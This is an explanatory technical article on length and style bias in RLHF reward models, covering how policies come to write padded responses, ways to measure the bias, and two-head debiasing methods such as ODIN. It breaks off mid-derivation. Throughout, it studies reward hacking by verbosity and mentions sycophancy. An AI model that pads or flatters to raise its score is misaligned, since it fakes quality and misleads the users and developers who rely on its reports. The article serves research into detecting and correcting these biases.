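# Reward models that separate length and style from quality

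## How reward models come to favor long responses

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train other language models because people cannot grade every response produced during training. The reward model scores the responses instead, and training shifts the language model (the policy) toward whatever scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

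Many reward models score longer responses higher than their content warrants. Researchers call this length bias, and similar biases exist for surface style such as list formatting. A policy trained to maximize a biased score can become wordier without becoming more useful. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and attributed this to over-optimization and to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

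One family of remedies splits the reward model's score into a part for length or style and a part for quality, then trains the policy on the quality part. The split has to remove the effect of length on the score, and this section explains how that effect arises.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, looks at a prompt x with two responses and picks the better one. The dataset then records a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Nobody writes down a score, so training has to find scores that would account for the choices. The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

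P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the first response 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would mean 88%, and a difference of 0 would mean 50%. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the annotator picked the response scored 1.5, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

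Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss also doesn't depend on why the annotator chose a response. Using any property of a response that helps predict the choice lowers the loss, even if the property is a spurious feature, which predicts the choice without being a reason for it.

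Developers can replace the learned score with a rule when answers can be checked, as in mathematics or code. Creative writing and open-ended conversation have no such rule. According to *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mainstream RLHF for these tasks still relies largely on scalar Bradley-Terry reward models.

### What the policy optimizes

The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example responses. Training then maximizes

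E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the SFT model, and the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the SFT model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen. This objective has an exact solution:

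π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network, the value function, predicted. Its main technique, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is to clip the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to change that probability greatly in one update.

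*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so a response is reinforced only if it scores above the group's mean. Developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

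Best-of-N draws N responses from the policy, without training it, and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger selection.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, with β log(π/π₀) as its implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity as a recurring result of DPO as well as RLHF.

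### From a lopsided dataset to a wordy policy

The bias toward long responses starts in the preference data. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set drawn from OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In that test set, the chosen response is the longer one in 66% of pairs. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same percentage for three other datasets: 55.7% for WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), 59.6% for Stack (technical answers, with upvotes as labels) and 63.1% for RLCD (synthetic dialogues).

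A reward model can get much of its accuracy from that imbalance. Always picking the longer response is correct on 66% of the OpenAssistant test pairs. The standard reward model that Chen and colleagues trained, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna, was correct on 70.1%. Its accuracy was 86.8% when the chosen response was longer, but 39.3%, worse than chance, when the rejected response was longer. These figures imply that the model picked the longer response in about 78% of pairs, while the annotators preferred it in 66%.

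To study why reward models favor length over subtler cues, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference for each training pair over several epochs. For most pairs it stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. The pairs it ranked correctly by a wide margin were mostly ones where the annotator had preferred the longer response. In most of its confident mistakes, the model scored the longer response higher when the annotator had preferred the shorter one. The model may therefore learn to favor length from a fairly small set of easy pairs. On WebGPT, where the longer answer wins only 55.7% of the time, the trained model's scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with length among eight responses to the same prompt. Balancing the data by length reduced such correlations in some cases but not all.

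The policy then amplifies the reward model's preference for length. Suppose two responses to a prompt are equally good and equally likely under the SFT model, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is only a 55% preference. But with β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer response by e², about 7.4, so it chooses that response over the shorter one 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it does so 98% of the time.

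*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the average of any bounded trait of a response rises under the KL-regularized optimum exactly when the trait has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses to that prompt. A parallel result holds for best-of-N, with a power of the reward's rank in place of the exponential. The paper studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the proof also applies to length, which is bounded when there is a token limit. When optimization is weak, the expected growth in length is roughly the covariance of length and reward, divided by β.

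If the policy raises its score in this way without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, it is reward hacking. Chen and colleagues call verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice.

### A reward that only counts tokens

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length, in an experiment that later work on length bias often refers to. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with standard PPO on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, then sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide. Within a bin, where length is nearly constant, only 2% of the total reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest of the gain came from outputs moving into longer bins.

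The researchers replaced the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, which peaks at 1 when the response hits a target length L and falls as the response gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. PPO and its KL penalty did not change. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest, and they ran the length reward without the KL penalty. AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators built on commercial language models, then compared each result with the SFT model's responses on 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

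| Method | WebGPT: tokens, win rate | Stack: tokens, win rate | RLCD: tokens, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

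A formula that does not depend on a response's wording did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. This casts serious doubt on such reward models and on win rate as a measure of progress.

The judge's preferences depended on more than length, though. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote shorter responses than the longest-of-eight baseline and still won more often. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty helps explain this. Padding and repetition are improbable under the SFT model and therefore heavily penalized, so the policy can add length with less penalty by writing something more descriptive. The results without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where the win rate drops almost to even, but not on Stack, where it hardly changes. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may have a length bias of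 their own, and the reward models date from 2023.

### Three claims that often run together

Length bias involves three claims: people prefer longer answers, reward models give length more weight than people do, and policies exploit that excess weight. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one can be true where the others are false, though discussions of length bias tend to treat them as one finding.

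The datasets show that people often choose the longer answer, but they may have good reason to. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a response into desirability (correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity) and the amount of information it carries. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times, which adds length without adding information, lost to a single copy. Because GPT-4 stood in for people, this is indirect evidence about human preferences. Still, it suggests that a good part of the 66% in OpenAssistant reflects the additional information in longer answers, and for some requests users want a long answer.

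The gap between 78% and 66% on OpenAssistant does not by itself show that reward models overstate people's preference for length, because a model that has to name a winner will name the likelier one every time. If length were the only clue available, the best possible guesser would pick the longer response in 100% of pairs. Comparing people and models on edited pairs gives a cleaner test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, inflating one feature while leaving the rest roughly alone, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models tested favored the verbose version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the presence of the feature had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a positive one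 with a reward model's (+0.36). The disagreement was widest for vagueness and jargon, so the averages should not be read as figures for length.

Some reward models, however, are biased against long responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded. An older model built on DeBERTa favored the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter verbosity, were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was padded.

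Exploitation of a reward model's length bias shows up only in a policy trained against it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO with a reward model increased the average response of the open model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A variant that rescales the reward to discourage length reached comparable or better chat quality at 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer responses.

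Testing a reward model before training may not reveal its length bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese lab MiniMax, describes reward models that favored longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Offline tests and advance fixes frequently failed to keep length bias out of the training run, so the lab monitored output length during training and recalibrated the reward model when length started to climb. A policy can also come to favor long responses when the reward model doesn't overstate annotators' preference for them. The policy that went from a 55% preference to writing the long response 88% of the time is an example, since 55% could be the annotators' actual preference.

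### Writing the reward as quality plus length

The basic proposal is to write the reward as a sum,

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + ℓ(x, y)

with q for quality and ℓ for length, fit the sum to the preference pairs, and give the policy only q. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), ℓ is a constant times the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues learn both parts, as two output heads on one network, and discard the length head before training the policy. Fitting the sum matters because annotators' choices do depend on length. With ℓ there to absorb that dependence, q has less reason to. In the example of the two equally good responses, the extra 0.2 would sit in ℓ, and a policy trained on q would go back to writing each of them half the time.

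The pairs constrain only the sum of q and ℓ. Moving 0.001 per token from ℓ to q leaves the Bradley-Terry probability of every pair in the dataset unchanged, and therefore the loss too. But if the longer response in that example has 200 more tokens, this change puts the 0.2 back in the quality score and returns the policy to 88%. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one, and that a larger sample does not help. A method that separates the two parts therefore needs a constraint from outside the choices, such as requiring q to have no correlation with length over a batch of responses.

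## Measuring how much a reward model depends on length or style

Before limiting the effect of length on a reward model's scores, a developer needs to know how much the scores depend on it. Three types of test are common. The first correlates scores with length. The second compares the model's accuracy on pairs where the better response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better response is shorter. The third edits a response and measures how the score changes. These tests can give different results for the same reward model, sometimes even showing bias in opposite directions.

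### Correlation with length

Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and lengths follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. A few very long responses can dominate it. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of the original values, so it measures how consistently scores rise or fall with length, even if the relationship is curved. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs in which the longer response scores higher, minus the share in which the shorter one does. Without ties, the chance that the reward model favors the longer response in a random pair is therefore (1 + τ)/2. The 78% on OpenAssistant corresponds to a τ of 0.56, and the annotators' 66% to 0.32.

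These correlations are easy to compute because they need only responses and scores, not human labels. But they can all miss a dependence on length when scores rise and then fall as responses get longer. For example, the length-only reward from the 2023 experiment, with the target set at 100 tokens, gives responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all exactly zero, although the score depends only on length. A plot of score against length would show the dependence.

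### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A bigger trap is the choice of which responses to compare. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 |
| A | 120 | 1 |
| B | 400 | 5 |
| B | 420 | 4 |

For each prompt, the longer response scores lower, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is −1. But the pooled Pearson correlation over all four responses is about +0.93, which looks like severe length bias.

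Kendall's τ shows where the pooled figure comes from. The four responses form six pairs. The longer response scores higher in all four pairs that match a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B, but the shorter one scores higher in both pairs that share a prompt. The pooled τ is (4 − 2)/6, or +0.33, and it is positive only because of the comparisons between responses to different prompts.

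Best-of-N never makes those comparisons because it chooses among responses to one prompt. Here it returns the 100-token response to A and the 400-token response to B. GRPO doesn't make those comparisons either. With group means of 1.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, its normalized scores are +1 for the shorter response and −1 for the longer one, so training on them would make responses shorter. PPO's value function predicts the expected score for the prompt, so it has a similar effect to GRPO's group mean.

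The higher scores for B may be meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the offset between prompts. A reward model that scored B's responses 2 and 1 would fit the preference data equally well. Best-of-N would make the same choices and GRPO would compute the same advantages, but the pooled correlation would fall from +0.93 to −0.07. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the KL-regularized optimum also does not change when a reward shifts by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

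Pooled and within-prompt correlations differ greatly on real data too. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and scored them with five reward models. The pooled correlation with length averaged 0.316 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.103. A correction can also bring the pooled correlation close to zero while increasing the within-prompt correlation.

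Within-prompt correlation is averaged over prompts, so a reward model with a correlation of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half would appear unbiased. It also ignores the scale of the scores, which varies a lot between reward models. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse responses, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between chosen and rejected responses of 2.8 points for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 10.7 for one from Skywork. Under the KL-regularized objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β but leaves the correlation unchanged. At equal correlation and equal β, the model with the wider spread of scores has a stronger effect on length, so the covariance of score and length is more informative for that objective. Scale matters less for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and not at all for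 best-of-N, which uses only their order.

### Accuracy when the better response is shorter

These correlations don't show whether the longer responses deserved their scores. Split accuracy compares the reward model's choices with the preference labels, separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which the rejected one is. On OpenAssistant, Chen and colleagues found accuracies of 86.8% and 39.3%, respectively. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so reward offsets between prompts cannot distort the measure.

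The test works for any feature that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied it to several features on the original RewardBench. Each cell below gives accuracy when the better response has more of the feature, then accuracy when it has less.

| Feature | FsfairX (Llama 3) | GRM (2B) | INF-ORM (70B) |
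|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1%, 77.9% | 89.9%, 89.3% | 96.7%, 95.7% |
| Paragraph breaks | 93.2%, 75.6% | 92.8%, 90.7% | 97.8%, 93.9% |
| Words shared with the prompt | 79.5%, 82.5% | 92.2%, 89.9% | 97.4%, 95.7% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8%, 71.1% | 94.3%, 85.6% | 97.9%, 90.7% |

FsfairX loses 17 points of accuracy when the better response is shorter, while the other two models lose about one. Exclamation marks affect all three, including the 70-billion-parameter model. Shinoda and colleagues also tested bold text, but when the better response had less bold, every accuracy was either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that very few pairs fell in that group.

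A gap in split accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model is biased. Pairs in which the shorter response is better may be harder to judge, in which case even a reward model that ignored length would show a gap. Split accuracy can also miss a real dependence on length if the worse responses are so bad that the model scores them lower regardless of length. Both problems come from using pairs as they happen to occur, and editing the responses is one way to avoid them.

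### Estimating a causal effect with edited responses

Longer answers often carry more information, so even a correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt doesn't show that length itself raises the score. The causal effect of length is how much the score would change if the same response became longer and nothing else about it changed.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the answer as an average treatment effect:

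ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the reward model, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of one response, identical except that y(1) has the attribute being measured, such as being long, and y(0) lacks it. Only one version exists in the data. A language model can write the other, which gives a counterfactual pair, but language models tend to change more than the instruction asks for. For example, GPT-4o corrects typos when asked to change something else.

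RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) rewrites each text twice so that changes the rewriter makes to every text cancel out. To test the method, Reber and colleagues picked an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE instead has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again, then compares the two rewrites. The second also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero.

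Written out, with Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w, each response contributes one difference:

- If y has the attribute: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
- If y lacks it: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages these over the dataset. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words in the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in average scores both moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

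A similar check on length used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model, because length should hardly affect whether a review counts as positive. The check used film reviews, resampled so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The plain difference in averages rose with this correlation. The estimate from single rewrites started near zero and became steadily more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

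Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption may not fully hold for length, because a language model has to add something, such as an example or a caveat, when it lengthens an answer, and has to choose what to drop when it shortens one. Whether an added example counts as part of "length" depends on the rewriting instruction, and Reber and colleagues accept that a different instruction measures a different attribute. Shortening long answers and lengthening short ones can also affect the reward by different amounts, so RATE estimates each effect separately.

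For several reward models that ranked highly at the time, the plain difference in averages gave much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. With one of the models, the Korean company NCSOFT tried to correct FsfairX's biases, including its length bias. By RATE's estimate, this reduced the length bias less than the plain comparison suggests, and the model may have started to penalize complexity.

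This is a good reason not to infer a causal effect from a correlation, but the correlation can still be harmful. Whatever its cause, a positive within-prompt covariance will make a policy's responses longer early in training. The causal effect matters for whether the policy can later raise its score by padding its responses. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a causal effect on the reward carries over to a policy trained on that reward.

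### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a fixed benchmark built from edited responses. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model cannot tell them apart by detecting which one came from a stronger model. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled solutions until they had one correct and one incorrect.

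Each response then comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In chat, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles, and in mathematics 319, 500 and 720. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark groups into three splits:

- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
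- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model at publication, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 28.4% on the hard comparisons in mathematics.

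The hard score is misleading on its own because a bias toward plain answers raises it. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model whose implicit DPO reward Liu and colleagues tested, had the best hard score among the top 20 models, at 69.4%. It scored only 57.5% on easy, however, because it favored plain answers. The gap between the easy and hard scores is a better measure of style dependence, and the normal split shows how well a model judges content when style is equal.

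The concise versions differ in content as well as style, because GPT-4o made them by summarizing, which removes information. The most elaborate style combines length with formatting. Benchmark scores are somewhat related to training results. Across policies trained with four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and performance on later tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

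More recent scores are higher, though some of the improvement comes from differences in averaging. Shinoda and colleagues report that INF-ORM, which led RewardBench in December 2025, scores 92.8%, 79.7% and 52.4% on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. But they also report a hard score of 49.8% for FsfairX, compared with 43.3% in the original benchmark, so INF-ORM's 52.4% may not be an improvement on the earlier 46.6%. INF-ORM's results also show how easy pairs can hide a bias. Its RewardBench accuracy differed by only one point between pairs where the better response was longer and pairs where it was shorter, but its RM-Bench accuracy drops 40 points from easy to hard pairs.

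*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on the hard split. The 2024 leader scores 54.7%, probably because the paper averages over all pairs, which gives more weight to the safety questions, where that model does very well. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scores 69.4% on the same scale with less than half the parameters. It does less well outside safety, scoring 55.0% on chat, 51.9% on code and 62.5% on mathematics.

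### How large the bias is in recent reward models

Fein and colleagues studied the same five reward models as Lamparth and colleagues, so results from several tests can be set side by side. Four of the models are recent, and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model, whose developers did nothing to control for length. The pooled figures are Spearman correlations on RewardBench 2. The within-prompt figures are Pearson correlations on AlpacaEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, over 64 responses per prompt from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The last column gives accuracy on the GSM8K padding test, first when the correct answer is concise and then when it is padded. All figures are for the models without any correction.

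| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K | Accuracy: concise, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.61 | +0.168 | +0.297 | 49.5%, 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.37 | −0.061 | +0.030 | 81.2%, 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.27 | +0.134 | +0.022 | 75.2%, 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.30 | +0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9%, 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.47 | +0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3%, 67.5% |

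Within prompts, the correlations for the four recent models are small, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's is negative on AlpacaEval. A reader who saw only the pooled column would conclude that all five models favor long responses, some of them strongly. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because they use different prompts and responses, but the same change of sign occurs in the example with prompts A and B.

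Small correlations between score and length still matter under strong selection. If score and length had a joint normal distribution, best-of-64 would pick a response longer than average by about 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation. For Skywork-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval, the difference would be 0.3 standard deviations. The responses come from a one-billion-parameter model, and the same reward model could show different correlations for a policy that writes differently.

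On GSM8K, the four recent models have within-prompt correlations between length and reward close to zero, yet padding the correct answer lowers their accuracy by 8 to 25 points. This is probably because padding produces lengths that ordinary samples rarely reach: the concise correct answers average 171 words and the padded ones 477. A reward model's scores can be nearly unrelated to length among typical answers and still drop for an answer almost three times as long.

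Some of that penalty may come from the rewriting. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pad each correct answer once, then compared the result with an incorrect answer that the model had not rewritten. By RATE's logic, any other change the rewriter made, such as muddling the explanation, counts toward the apparent effect of length. Shortening the padded answers again and scoring the results would help separate the effect of length from the other effects of rewriting.

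Fein and colleagues also measured biases that have little to do with length. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models scored those answers above a plainly stated wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. *HARVE* includes a related test on legal and policy questions, using pairs of responses of nearly equal length in which the worse one leaves out appropriate caveats. One 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the properly cautious response higher in only 21% of pairs.

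Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models would favor a wrong answer when the prompt included a user's suggestion of it. On questions the models ranked correctly without the suggestion, they favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Moving the correct answer among positions A to D on multiple-choice mathematics questions also changed accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8 to 28 points depending on the model.

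The last bias they measured is toward the writing style of particular language models. For each response, they computed how probable it was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated that with the reward. Over ten language models, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For the recent reward models, these correlations are larger than any within-prompt correlation with length in the table. However, they pool responses across prompts, so the same objection applies to them as to pooled length correlations.

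## Training separate heads for length and quality

Preference pairs determine only the sum of a quality score and a length score, so a method that splits the reward needs another way to capture length in one score and keep it out of the other. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a second, smaller reward model that they expected to learn mostly length. *ODIN* (February 2024) computes both scores with one network and penalizes correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens.

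### A small model to absorb the bias

Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together on the same preference pairs. The main expert had 7 billion parameters and started from an SFT model. The bias-only expert had 560 million and started from BLOOMZ, a pretrained multilingual model. They then discarded the bias-only expert and ran PPO on the main expert's scores, so the second model added no computation to policy training.

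Together the two models form a product of experts, which multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result. For a preference pair, this is equivalent to adding their scores. If the main expert scores the chosen response above the rejected one by a margin of *a*, and the bias-only expert does so by a margin of *b*, the Bradley-Terry model gives odds of e^a and e^b that the annotator will prefer the chosen response. Multiplying these odds gives e^(a+b), which corresponds to a probability of σ(a + b). The combined score has the same form as r = q + ℓ, but a whole network computes each term.

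The bias-only expert accounts for the length effect first, so the main expert has less reason to learn it. Each pair pushes on the main expert's scores with a force of 1 − σ(a + b), the probability that the two models together give to the wrong response. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 66% of pairs, the bias-only expert scores longer responses 0.66 higher, and the main expert has learned nothing. Since σ(0.66) is about 0.66, each pair won by the longer response pushes the main expert toward length with a force of 0.34, and each pair won by the shorter response pushes it away with a force of 0.66. Pairs won by the longer response are 66% of the data, so the pushes cancel (0.66 × 0.34 = 0.34 × 0.66). Without the bias-only expert, every pair would push with a force of 0.5, and the average push toward length would be 0.16.

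If the main expert learned the length effect first, training would not push the bias-only expert to learn it, and discarding the bias-only expert would not remove it. Shen and colleagues therefore tried to make length easy for the bias-only expert, a small model, to learn and everything else hard. They gave it a higher learning rate than the main expert (8 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶), because small models with high learning rates tend to pick up simple patterns. They also added random noise to its input, which garbles the meaning of a response but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Neither model receives the length as a label, however, so nothing guarantees that the bias-only expert learns length, or only length.

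The bias-only expert seems able to learn much more than length. On HH, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, an ordinary reward model built on BLOOMZ was correct on 66.94% of pairs. The main expert was correct on 67.11% with the product of experts alone and on 67.53% with the noise as well. (The paper's table labels these two rows "w/o", apparently meaning "with".) In the version with noise, the bias-only expert was correct on 66.58%, less than a point behind the main expert. Across model sizes, its accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Counting tokens doesn't take billions of parameters, so the larger bias-only experts were probably scoring content too. Training pushes the main expert less to learn whatever the bias-only expert has already learned about content, and that knowledge is lost when the bias-only expert is discarded.

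The main expert's scores also kept most of their correlation with length. Pooled over the HH evaluation set, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

Even this partial separation made policies less wordy. PPO with an ordinary reward model made the Alpaca policy's responses to HH prompts 34% longer than the SFT model's, while PPO with the main expert made them 14% longer. During training, length kept climbing with the ordinary reward model but leveled off after a slight rise with the main expert. Human judges, counting ties as half a win, preferred the main expert's policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time and to the SFT model 54.2% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge,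 the rates were 59.6% and 56.4%. The human figures come from a limited number of samples.

Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca policy on the bias-only expert alone, which further tests the separation. On HH prompts, this policy's responses were 33% longer than the SFT model's, but a separate reward model built on GPT-J scored them lower (0.148 compared with 0.191). So the bias-only expert did reward length that didn't raise a different model's score. But the debiased LLaMA reward model scored this policy higher than the policy trained on a debiased reward (2.93 compared with 2.85 on HH, and 3.85 compared with 3.43 on a second dataset). If the main expert had stopped rewarding what the bias-only expert learned, it should not have scored the policy trained on the bias-only expert higher.

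### Two heads on one network

ODIN gives the length part a label. A single transformer reads the prompt and response and produces a vector of features h. An ordinary reward model multiplies h by one vector of weights to get the score. ODIN has two weight vectors, and so two heads:

q(x, y) = W_Q h and ℓ(x, y) = W_L h

Here q is the quality score and ℓ is the length score. Chen and colleagues named the method after Odin, the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom, because it discards the length head before policy training.

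The first term of the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the heads:

L_R = −log σ( [q(x, y⁺) + ℓ(x, y⁺)] − [q(x, y⁻) + ℓ(x, y⁻)] )

The sum equals (W_Q + W_L)h, the output of an ordinary reward model with weights W_Q + W_L. The second head therefore makes no new rankings possible, and this loss does not depend on how that total is divided between the heads.

The second term settles the division. It uses the Pearson correlation ρ between scores and token counts over a batch of responses:

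L_L = |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(ℓ, length)

The absolute-value term pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward zero from either side, and the other term pushes the length head's correlation with length toward +1. Together, the two terms have a lowest possible value of 0 − 1 = −1. The quality head has no label of its own, so it learns whatever helps predict the annotators' choices and is not correlated with length. Chen and colleagues supervise the length head because separating length from quality without any supervision would require other assumptions about the model and the data.

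At a value of −1, the length head must be a rising straight-line function of length, ℓ = a + b · length, and the quality score must be the combined score minus that line. Only one slope leaves the remainder uncorrelated with length:

b = cov(r, length) / var(length), where r = q + ℓ

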